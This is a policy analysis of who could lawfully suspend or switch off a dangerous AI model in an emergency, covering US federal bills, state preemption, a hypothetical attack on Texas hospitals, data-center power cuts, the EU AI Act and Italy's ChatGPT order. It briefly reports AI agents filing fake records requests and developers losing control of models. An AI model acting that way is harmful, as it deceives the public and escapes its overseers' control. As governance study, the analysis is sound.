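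Anthropic circulated its own draft among lawmakers until Politico published it on October 16. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (October 2026). In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that this might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. He has a point, since in June the Commerce Department needed only a letter to stop one. But a judge can issue a temporary order within a day or so, and in June would have asked for the evidence that the department never published.

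Sponsors unveiled a narrower House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, in July, after the Hugging Face breach (Baeza Garcia 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

### Which state laws "specifically regulate" AI development?

The Great American AI Act came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte had supported the failed 2025 freeze on state AI laws and spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan agreed in exchange for federal rules on transparency, incident reporting and audits.

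The June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Development meant what a developer does to a model before deploying it, including training it, fine-tuning it (giving it further training to adjust its behavior) and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still have enforced laws that apply to everyone, such as consumer protection statutes, and laws about what happens after deployment.

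Some commentators thought that this clause would displace only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The sponsor's *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) also lists a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another that requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects courts to go further and consider what a state law does as well as what its text regulates (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). He relies partly on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California had banned the sale of certain meat instead. The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, courts would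 strike down a state law on chatbots if companies could realistically obey it only by changing how they train their models.

Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced parts of a Texas law that forbid developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, along with Colorado's new law on automated decisions. He is less sure about state laws that protect children from chatbots, such as Idaho's. His reading is likely but not certain, because he concedes that no existing preemption statute uses the words "specifically regulating" and that the statutes in the precedents he cites were broader.

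Minnesota's nudification law does not mention training a model, so a court that looked only at its wording would leave it in force. A court that looked at its effect would ask how companies can comply. xAI complied by restricting Grok for Minnesota users, and there is no report that it retrained the model. The law would probably survive under Bullock's reading too, at least for hosted models.

The developer of an open-weight image model cannot filter requests on other people's computers. If Minnesota's law covers that developer, it could comply only by training the model differently or by not releasing it. Bullock's reasoning would then favor preemption. Minnesota might lose its power over open-weight models, which are the hardest to recall, while keeping its power over services like Grok.

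### When the remedy is retraining

The line between development and deployment matters most once a dangerous product is in use. If a popular chatbot gave people lethal medical advice and filters caught only some of it, a state could still have used an AI law under the June draft to stop the company from offering the chatbot to its residents, since offering a product comes after deployment. But the lasting remedy might be to retrain the model, and the draft counted training as development.

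The company could argue that the corrected version is a model it has not yet deployed, so states may not regulate its training. The state could reply that the chatbot is already on the market, so repairing it is a post-deployment activity. The draft's definition supports either argument. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a technology policy group, warned more generally that the line becomes hard to draw when a state law requires changes to how a company trains or tests a model.

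Even a state that required Anthropic's remedy for Fable 5, a new classifier, could have faced the objection that it was regulating development, because the classifier was itself an AI model.

A state in this position would have good reason to order the product off the market, because that would be the legally safest power to use. California's DMV was in a similar position with Cruise in 2023. A state attorney general could avoid some of the difficulty by asking a court to order a repair under an ordinary consumer protection law, which the draft left in place, but a lawsuit would be slow in an emergency.

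### The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23, three weeks after Fable 5 came back online. It includes a detailed emergency power, which the June draft lacked.

The Commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The threshold for a catastrophe, in casualties or property damage, is the same as in California's law. The process has two stages:

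- **Provisional order:** The secretary makes a preliminary determination, and the order takes effect when the company receives it. The company must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
- **Final order:** The secretary makes a written finding with reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after a new finding based on current facts.

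A company has ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the secretary must then rule within 30 days. Every order must state what would end it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

These rules address several complaints about the Fable 5 shutdown. Anthropic would have known what it had to do, and the secretary could have limited the order to particular users or uses. But a company could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds, so a shutdown as short as Fable 5's 18 days could end before a judge reviewed the evidence. The department that issued the order would also hold the hearing.

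The bill would make this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would not apply to states, but they would lose the power to impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. Those states might still argue that the clause spares their laws, since it bars only "new" obligations and their laws already exist. The clause covers fewer subjects than the June version, but it has no expiration date.

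Orders to shut down a model are not among the three areas. The FRONTIER Act would neither expressly override nor clearly protect a state law that let the governor suspend a dangerous model. States would keep the power to regulate how businesses and the public use AI, but only if the rules put no obligations on developers over "model development, training, evaluation, or release." A developer could also argue conflict preemption, on the ground that Congress had given the decision to the Commerce secretary with careful limits. That argument would be strongest if the secretary had examined the same model and decided to leave it running.

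*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California unveiled proposals in November 2026 that included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories. The July bill would probably have blocked the monitors, because they would be outside auditors, and left the courts to decide whether to allow the shutdowns.

The federal emergency power would also leave many dangerous products to existing law. The Cruise collision injured one person, and the fake nudes Grok generated would be hard to describe as a single catastrophic incident. States would remain responsible for responding to much of the harm that AI products have caused so far.

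### Would the states be told?

Under both the June draft and the July bill, state attorneys general could sign up to receive the incident reports that developers send to the federal government. The July bill would produce more reports than California's law does. Developers would have 72 hours to report that a model's weights had been stolen or that they had lost control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach.

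The July bill would let the Commerce Department write rules for passing reports to the states, but would not require it to or set a deadline. The reports would go to state attorneys general, who are mainly lawyers and investigators. An emergency manager or a city would have to rely on its state's attorney general, or on the developer's separate duty to alert a law enforcement agency within 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger.

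The states would have no right to be told about an emergency order. The Commerce secretary would have to send every order to congressional committees within three days and publish the final ones, but could leave provisional orders unpublished. Hashim and colleagues mention no duty to inform the states in their comparison of the three bills pending in December.

Trahan's office argued that sharing enforcement with the states would mean the federal government "isn't a single point of failure." That is true for the reporting and audit requirements, since a participating state attorney general could seek a court order and penalties of up to $1 million a day. The state's case would have to pause, though, if the US attorney general sued over the same violations. Only the US attorney general could enforce an order to stop a model.

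### A national rule or a federal floor?

Supporters of a single national rule usually start by citing the cost of complying with many different rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasted the bill with "a fifty-state patchwork." That complaint is weaker for frontier safety. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS, found that the states' more demanding proposals had failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

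Bullock makes a better case for federal rules, based on what governments are able to do. Illinois will require audits, but companies will pay their own auditors, and the law gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules. He expects auditors to compete to be the least troublesome. The Commerce Department could license auditors and revoke their licenses. He says xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones safety framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. The federal government has far more staff and expertise, and building up more would take a long time.

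This is a strong argument for a federal law, but it doesn't show that the law should bar stricter state rules. The Commerce Department could license auditors while Illinois kept its own requirements. Preemption was included mainly to win Republican support. Bullock himself would accept a narrow trade, in which Congress replaced the state frontier AI laws with stronger federal versions of the same rules, but he thought the June draft would do more harm than good.

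Critics of the June draft wanted a floor. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft takes the existing floor and "turns it into a federal ceiling," according to a report carried by ArcaMax. He described state lawmakers as a backstop who had acted on technology while Congress stalled. Bullock worried most about laws that states had not yet passed. As AI becomes more capable, states will probably want stronger rules in 2027 and 2028 than they could have passed in 2026, and Congress might not update its own law in time.

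Trahan's office replied that the three-year limit would force Congress to revisit the subject. That would have helped, but three years is a long time in AI, and the July bill left the limit out. Much would also depend on who ran the Commerce Department. Bullock notes that Secretary Lutnick had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. If a state thought the department was neglecting its job, it could not write stricter rules in the areas a federal ceiling covered.

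A federal floor also has a drawback, because the strictest state's training rules could in effect apply to everyone, including people whose representatives voted against them. A single rule would be most useful for containment if several governments gave one company incompatible orders during an emergency. But neither preemption clause was designed for that problem. The June clause dealt with development, and the July clause dealt with disclosures, audits and reports.

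### What the new Congress may change

Neither the House nor the Senate came close to passing any of these bills before the November elections. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump remained opposed to regulation. In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill between the elections and January (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). A deal on the Senate draft was still far off at that point.

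Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Thune will no longer be majority leader and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. After the elections, Trahan released the revised FRONTIER Act, which replaces the ceiling with a floor and adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself. She was still talking to Obernolte, but he had not formally joined the new bill.

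The parties are closer on emergency shutdowns than on state laws. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue." But Trump could veto a bill that leaves stricter state laws in place. Democrats would need some Republican votes to get past a Senate filibuster and many to override a veto. If Republicans again ask for preemption in return, the narrow clause in the July bill is an obvious place to start, since Obernolte and Trahan have both supported it. By then New York's frontier law will be in force, and Congress would be overriding rules that developers had already begun to follow.

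## Could a governor or a county switch a model off in an emergency?

None of the federal bills would give a governor the power to stop a model, and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois don't either. A governor who wanted to stop one today would have to rely on the general emergency powers that states use for floods and epidemics. There is no public report that any governor has tried. Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, issued an order on AI cyberattacks on October 23, 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had filed fake records requests on a state education website. StateScoop's *Virginia governor orders statewide plan to address AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes a response plan, a consortium of agencies, universities and companies, and regular briefings, but mentions no power to cut off a model.

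### A hypothetical attack on Texas hospitals

Suppose attackers are using a hosted model run by a San Francisco company to break into hospital computers across Texas. Hospitals are diverting ambulances and postponing operations. A New Hampshire hospital did the same in November 2026 during a suspected cyber incident with no known link to AI, according to DysruptionHub's *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* (2026). The company closes every account it can connect to the attacks but refuses to suspend the model for everyone else, and the attackers keep opening new accounts. The governor of Texas declares a disaster and orders the company to cut off service.

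The governor has to decide whose service to cut off, because the attackers could be anywhere.

| Order | Effect on the attacks | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Close the attackers' accounts | Small, since the company is already trying | Hardly any |
| Cut off users in Texas | None on attackers elsewhere | Texans lose a lawful service |
| Block hacking requests from all users | Possibly large | Texas would be changing a product sold in every state |
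| Suspend the model for everyone | Ends the attackers' use of this model | Texas would be deciding for the whole country |

xAI's restrictions for Minnesota suggest that a company could obey an order limited to Texas users. But Minnesota was trying to stop its own residents from misusing Grok, while Texas is trying to stop people who may never have been there.

### Does the state's emergency law reach the company?

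Declaring an emergency would be easier than switching off a model. Texas law lets the governor declare a disaster over a "cybersecurity event". Colorado's governor declared an emergency in 2018 after ransomware hit the state transportation department. Cities can declare emergencies too. Suisun City, California, which has about 30,000 people, did so in August 2026 after malware hit its 911 systems, according to TechSpot's *A California city just declared an emergency* (2026).

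It is less clear what a Texas governor can order once the declaration is in place. The Texas Disaster Act gives the governor's emergency orders the force of law, but the specific powers it lists are mostly physical, such as controlling the movement of people, the occupancy of buildings and the use of private property. A governor can use the power over buildings to close a bar, but a chatbot company may have no building in Texas. The state could argue that the general power to issue orders covers new dangers, and the Texas Supreme Court read the act broadly in 2023, when it sided with Governor Greg Abbott against counties that had required masks.

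Governors lost some COVID-19 cases over the limits of their emergency powers. In May 2020 the Wisconsin Supreme Court voted 4–3 to strike down the state's stay-at-home order because the health department had not followed the procedure for making rules. That October the Michigan Supreme Court held that Governor Gretchen Whitmer had lost her emergency powers at the end of April, when the legislature declined to extend them. Legislatures in many states then limited their governors' powers, and in 2021 Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature agrees to more. Those limits would have little effect in the first week of an attack on hospitals, but they could stop a governor from keeping a model off for months. Thirty-five state constitutions also let the legislature take special measures to keep government running after a disaster, though legislatures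 have rarely used those clauses and courts have hardly interpreted them.

A state court can hear some cases against companies based in other states. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Supreme Court let Montana and Minnesota courts hear lawsuits over crashes there, even though Ford had first sold the cars involved elsewhere, because Ford served both states' markets. By the same reasoning, a Texas court could hear a case against a San Francisco company that sells to Texans.

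Making the company obey would be harder. Texas can fine someone at most $1,000 for breaking an emergency order, although its attorney general could ask a judge for an injunction with stiffer penalties for disobedience. California must honor the final judgments of Texas courts, but an executive order is not a judgment, and states do not have to enforce each other's criminal penalties. In the short run, Texas could act only against what the company has in Texas, such as state contracts, offices and data centers.

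### Would federal law displace the order?

Federal law would probably not displace the whole order, because Congress has passed no general AI statute that the order would conflict with. Hacking is a federal crime, but states have their own hacking laws. The company might cite Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that other people provide and overrides inconsistent state law. That defense looks weak when the company's own model writes the attack code, though the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

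Federal users are a more serious problem for Texas, because a state cannot regulate the federal government's own operations, and those in Texas include veterans' hospitals and military bases. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that Maryland could not require the driver of a mail truck to get a state license. An order to suspend the model for everyone would also take it away from federal agencies, so the Justice Department could go to court the same day.

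Federal officials might also want the model left on, perhaps because investigators were using its records to trace the attackers. Their request would not override the governor's order, because a request has no legal force. If Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act, with its detailed federal process for suspending models, the company would have a better argument that federal law overrides the order.

### Would it survive the Commerce Clause?

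After *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the company could not win merely by showing that a Texas order affected business elsewhere. Its best precedent would be *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982). Illinois had given a state official the power to block some corporate takeover offers, including offers to shareholders in other states. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it let Illinois stop a nationwide transaction for a small local benefit.

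A governor who suspended a model for everyone would also stop transactions nationwide, but the local benefit would be much larger, since patients could die. A judge might therefore leave the order in place for a few days, but would be less likely to if the company could show that blocking hacking requests would protect the hospitals nearly as well. An order limited to Texas users should easily survive in court, but it would do little to protect the hospitals.

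### How courts treated emergency health orders

The governor's lawyers would probably cite *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, a 1905 case about smallpox vaccination. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that judges should overturn a health measure only if it had no real or substantial relation to public health, or if it plainly violated constitutional rights. He left room for exceptions, such as for a person whom vaccination would endanger. The decision predates most of modern free speech law, so it does not establish how much an emergency weakens free speech rights.

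At first, the Supreme Court deferred to governors on COVID-19. In May 2020 it voted five to four to leave in place California's attendance limit for religious services, 25% of a building's capacity or 100 people, whichever was lower. Chief Justice John Roberts, citing *Jacobson*, wrote that officials need broad latitude when the science is uncertain and that unelected judges are poorly placed to second-guess them.

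Six months later the Court changed direction. New York had limited religious services to 10 people in its worst-hit areas and 25 in the next tier, while some businesses it considered essential had no such limits. The Court blocked the limits by five votes to four in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020), writing that "even in a pandemic, the Constitution cannot be put away and forgotten." Justice Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, which explains the change at least as much as the passage of time does. The Court went further in *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021) and held that a state needs a very strong justification whenever it treats any comparable secular activity better than religious exercise.

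Courts would probably give a Texas order some deference in its first days, while nobody knew how many hospitals the attackers had reached. The New York case suggests the order would run into trouble later if Texas suspended one company's model but not rival models that could do the same thing. The company would ask why, much as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it showed that other models could find the same flaws as Fable 5.

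### Is switching off a model a restriction on speech?

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) considered whether the First Amendment would allow federal rules that require approval before a model's release. They think the Constitution probably does not protect a model's weights, but they expect courts to protect much of what people write with a model and the public's right to read it.

The level of First Amendment protection depends on how a court classifies the order. Courts presume that a government ban on publishing particular information is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage." It met that standard before a federal trial judge in 1979, when a magazine planned to print what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Licensing rules face an easier test if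 they set clear criteria, require quick decisions, provide access to a judge and put the burden of proof on the government. Rules aimed at what software does, rather than what it expresses, are even easier to defend.

The governor of Texas would do best to order the company to block requests for help breaking into computers, and to offer it a hearing within days. Suspending the whole model would also stop students from getting help with essays and doctors from looking up drug interactions, so a court could easily find that Texas had restricted far more speech than necessary.

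In August 2011 a local agency, Bay Area Rapid Transit, shut down cell phone service in several San Francisco stations to head off a protest. California later passed a law that generally requires governments to get a court order before interrupting phone service. Officials can act first if lives are in immediate danger, but they must then promptly ask a judge to approve the interruption. The law does not cover chatbots, but it would be a sensible model for a state that wanted similar rules for them.

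### If California gave the order

California's governor could much more easily act against a company in San Francisco. State law lists cyberterrorism as a possible cause of an emergency and lets the governor use all of the state's police power in the affected area. State officials could visit the company's offices and take it to a local court. The Commerce Clause objection would also be weaker, because California would be regulating what a company does in California. Closing a contaminated food plant, for example, is not unconstitutional just because shoppers in other states lose the product.

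California's emergency law, however, covers only dangers to people and property in California. If the attackers were hitting only Texas hospitals, the emergency would fall outside the California governor's emergency powers, even though the company is in California. All 50 states belong to a compact for helping each other in disasters, but it is mainly for lending people and equipment, and it gives one governor no right to demand that another use emergency powers against a company.

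California would also bear much of the cost of a shutdown, in lost business and tax revenue, while Texas got most of the benefit, so a California governor might reasonably hesitate. But attackers would seldom limit themselves to one state, and one California hospital among the victims would probably be enough to justify a declaration. California's officials would then be deciding for users in every state, as Commerce Secretary Lutnick did in June, but without any national responsibility.

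### If the model were open-weight

If the attackers were running an open-weight model on their own machines, the governor would have no company to order to shut it off. Texas could order cloud companies in the state to stop running copies, but the attackers could rent computers elsewhere.

State and local governments have much more power to defend the hospitals than to switch off the model. Hospitals need state licenses, and many belong to counties or public hospital districts. A governor can order them to disconnect vulnerable systems, or can send in the National Guard. Minnesota's governor sent the Guard's cyber specialists when hackers attacked Saint Paul's city computers in July 2025. In Texas, a county judge, who is the county's chief elected official, can declare a local disaster and help move patients and ambulances to hospitals that still work. These measures leave the model running,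 but officials can take them without knowing which model the attackers are using.

### Cutting off the electricity

A state that could not make a company switch off its model might try to cut power to the computers that run it. Texas has a law that comes close to this, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025 to regulate large electricity users. It was a response to the freeze of February 2021, when millions of Texas households lost power while large industrial users nearby kept running, as Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG pointed out in explaining the law. According to a Texas Legislature committee analysis, the law is meant to protect households by making large users share the cuts in a shortage.

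The law works in two ways. The first applies in the last stage of a shortage, when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders utilities to cut off customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. Utilities must have the equipment and a procedure to cut off any customer that connects directly to the high-voltage network after December 31, 2025, except certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities. They must consult the customer first if they can. Data centers that connected by that date are exempt.

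The other power applies earlier in a shortage, to new or expanded sites that use more than 75 megawatts, or a lower threshold if the state's utility commission sets one. If such a site has backup generators that can meet at least half of its demand, ERCOT can have the site's utility order it to use them or cut its consumption. A data center could comply fully by switching to its own generators, which would keep all its models running.

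A governor could not use this law by declaring a hospital emergency, because both powers depend on a shortage of electricity. Ordinary utility regulation is no better suited, because state commissions regulate prices and reliability, and utilities generally have to serve customers who pay their bills and follow safety rules. The governor might have a stronger claim under the Disaster Act's power to commandeer private property, which could cover a data center in Texas. But the state would have to compensate the owner, and a large data center can cost billions of dollars.

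Texas has more control over data centers that are not yet connected. In August 2026 Governor Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to join the grid. Projects could lose access if they failed to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). New connections paused during the audit (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). State regulators can also attach conditions to their approval. In July they approved an AI data center beside a wind farm but required it to cut its power use rapidly in grid emergencies (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*).

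A state could in principle add a condition about dangerous AI to such approvals, but the legislature would probably have to authorize it. So far the pressure in Texas has been to loosen conditions, because the state wants the investment. In September the commission dropped a proposed non-refundable connection fee and gave developers more time to start drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

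### Local permits and moratoria

Cities and counties in most states decide what people can build and where. Some have used that power to pause data center construction, usually over noise, water and electricity prices. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025. Texas counties have no general zoning power, so they would struggle to do the same.

A moratorium stops new buildings, but owners of existing ones generally have a legal right to keep using them unless they break the terms of a permit. Air quality permits give local officials some control over a data center that is already running. In July 2025 the health department of Shelby County, Tennessee, granted xAI a permit for 15 gas turbines at its Memphis data center, after environmental groups had complained that the company was running turbines without one. The department could enforce the limits in that permit,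 but it could not use them to punish xAI for what Grok says, and a judge who suspected that motive would probably block the attempt.

### Federal emergency powers over electricity

The federal government's main emergency power over electricity is Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935. It lets the energy secretary order temporary changes to how the grid runs in a war or an emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of fuel. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* counts 39 events that led to such orders between 2000 and October 1, 2026, 23 of them weather-related. The purpose of the orders has been to keep electricity flowing, mostly by letting power plants run when they otherwise could not.

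In 2026 the Energy Department began using this power on data centers' own generators. A January 24 order let ERCOT direct data centers and other large users to run their backup generators as a last resort (Department of Energy, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026). In October the department gave the same authority for four days to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions*, 2026).

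Federal emergency powers could conflict with a county's effort to keep a model offline. An order under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act can override state and local environmental rules for the hours when the emergency requires it. If a county had restricted a data center's diesel generators to keep the model from running, and a heat wave then strained the grid, federal officials could order the generators back on.

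The energy secretary probably could not use Section 202(c) in a dispute about AI alone. In September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open past its planned retirement, ruling that the section covers only risks to the grid that need an immediate response from the department. Cutting off a data center leaves more electricity for everyone else, so the secretary could not easily claim that the grid required Texas to reconnect it. The ruling would also make it hard for the secretary to use the section to cut off a data center because of what its models were doing.

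Congress added another power in 2015 for attacks on the grid. Once the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order measures to protect critical electrical equipment for up to 15 days at a time. That law might fit better if attackers turned from hospitals to power stations, but using it to shut down an AI company's computers would be untested.

### Why closing one data center may not be enough

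A company that serves millions of people usually runs copies of its model in several data centers, often in several states and on computers rented from different cloud providers. When one site fails, software sends users' requests to the others. If Texas cut off one data center, the model might slow down or the company might limit each customer's use, but an attacker could keep using a copy in Virginia or Oregon. Stopping the model this way would require every state with a copy to act at about the same time. In June 2026, Anthropic's own staff switched off two models worldwide in less than five hours.

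Closing a data center would also hurt its other customers, because cloud providers host many businesses in the same buildings. Those customers might include the hospitals under attack, which could lose their patient records.

Cutting the power makes more sense when the dangerous computing happens in one place. Developers often train their largest models on a single cluster, and a thief might be running the only stolen copy of a model in one known building. A governor with legal authority to close such a building could stop the training run or the stolen copy for as long as the power stayed off and the generators had no fuel.

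## How have other laws divided emergency authority between levels of government?

No American law sets out which other governments a governor should tell when cutting the power to a stolen AI model, who could overrule the order or how long it could last. The European Union has a procedure that settles these points for AI, and the United States has arrangements that do so for nuclear accidents and cyberattacks.

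### How one European country can ban an AI system

The European Union (EU) has 27 member countries and an executive, the European Commission, so its problem resembles the American one. Its AI Act dates from 2024, and legislators amended it in July 2026. Each country appoints a market surveillance authority, a regulator that polices products on sale. The procedure for dangerous AI systems is in Article 79, which has applied since August 2, 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*. The amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) sets out these steps:

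1. A national authority that has good reason to think a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights checks whether it complies with the act. This step has no deadline.
2. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
3. If the company fails to do so, the authority restricts or bans the system in its own country. It must notify the Commission and the other countries without undue delay, and include the company's side of the argument.
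4. The other countries and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the act's outright prohibitions.
5. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the system too.
6. If somebody objects, Article 81 gives the Commission six months from the notification to decide, or 60 days for a prohibited system. Every country must then follow a ban that the Commission upholds, and the first country must lift one that it rejects.

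The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a general law on product safety checks, lets national authorities act faster in an emergency. An authority normally has to give a company at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. In urgent cases it can act first, as long as it hears the company as soon as possible afterward and promptly reviews its decision. If a product presents a serious risk, the authority must tell the European Commission immediately.

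This favors caution, because the country that acts first can impose a ban without persuading anyone beforehand, and the ban stays in place while it is disputed. A mistaken ban could last six months, but only in one country. It could also take six months for a justified ban to reach a country that disagreed with it, and the system could go on harming people there.

The procedure has a large gap for now. An authority can use Article 79 only if it finds that a system breaks the act, and the 2026 amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, an authority can rely mostly on the act's prohibitions and transparency rules. Article 82, which covers high-risk systems that are dangerous even though they comply with the act, will also be of little use before those dates.

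### Why Brussels handles the biggest chatbots

The European Commission alone enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses.

The July 2026 amendments gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over many finished products as well. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the office supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure. ChatGPT and Claude appear to fall under the office, since OpenAI and Anthropic build them on their own models. A national authority worried about one of them can ask the office to step in, and the office has up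 to four months to reply.

That makes sense for a hosted model, because one order from Brussels can cover all 27 countries. But four months is too long to wait in an emergency, and the amended article has no shorter deadline for urgent requests. The office could act sooner, but if it did not, the national authority could not use the AI Act to act in its place.

Sexual deepfakes are an example of how the split works. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban is narrower than Minnesota's because it allows images to which the person has explicitly consented, and it covers a general image generator only if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. National authorities would handle a small nudification app built on another company's model, subject to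 the 30-day and 60-day limits. Grok is built on xAI's own model, so a national authority would have to refer it to Brussels.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy twice acted before its neighbors, using privacy law because the AI Act's procedure did not yet apply. ChatGPT suffered a data breach on March 20, 2023. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

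On April 12, the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, *ChatGPT*, 2023). OpenAI had until April 30 to explain how it used people's data, let them object to that use, offer ways to correct or erase false information about them, and ask users' ages. ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28 (Chan, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*, 2023). The shutdown lasted about four weeks, longer than Fable 5's, but OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had a written list of what it needed to do.

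The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was a harder case. Millions of people downloaded it within days of its release in January 2025, and the Garante asked the two companies behind it how they used personal data. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply entirely unsatisfactory and restricted the service the same day, January 30 (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, *Intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). Such an order works only if the company cooperates or if app stores and internet providers help. It also could not stop people from running their own copies of the model, because DeepSeek had published the weights.

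By mid-February, data protection authorities in several other countries had begun their own actions, according to The Star's *DeepSeek may face further regulatory actions, EU privacy watchdog says* (2025). The European Data Protection Board, which brings those authorities together, had set up a task force on ChatGPT after Italy's first order. At its February meeting, it extended the task force's work to AI enforcement in general and created a quick response team for urgent cases, according to the minutes (EDPB (2025)). Italy acted first and coordination came later, which is roughly how the AI Act's procedure is supposed to work.

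Italy's Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a Rome court annulled the fine on March 18, 2026. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) reasoned that Ireland's regulator had become OpenAI's lead authority in February 2024, after the company set up an Irish subsidiary. The Garante had lawfully opened its case a month earlier, but should have transferred it to Ireland. The lawsuit concerned the fine and an order to run a publicity campaign, not the 2023 shutdown. EU privacy law still lets a national regulator take urgent measures in its own country for up to three months, even when another country's regulator has the lead.

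Congress could adopt a version of this procedure. A state attorney general could suspend a dangerous model for the state's residents and notify the Commerce Department and the other states. The department would then have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to cancel the suspension or extend it nationwide. The anti-commandeering rule bars Congress from making the other states impose the suspension themselves, as the EU requires its members to do, so the federal government would have to issue and enforce the nationwide order.

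### Conflicting advice at Three Mile Island

American nuclear law divides emergency authority very differently, largely because of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. On March 28, one of the plant's reactors lost cooling water, and part of its core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, could advise the state on protecting residents, but Governor Dick Thornburgh had the authority to decide whether to evacuate them.

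On Friday morning a helicopter measured high radiation directly above one of the plant's vents. NRC staff near Washington mistakenly thought the reading was taken away from the plant and recommended that the state evacuate people up to ten miles downwind. The state's radiation experts disagreed because readings on the ground were much lower. Meanwhile, the county's emergency director had gone on the radio to say that an evacuation might be coming.

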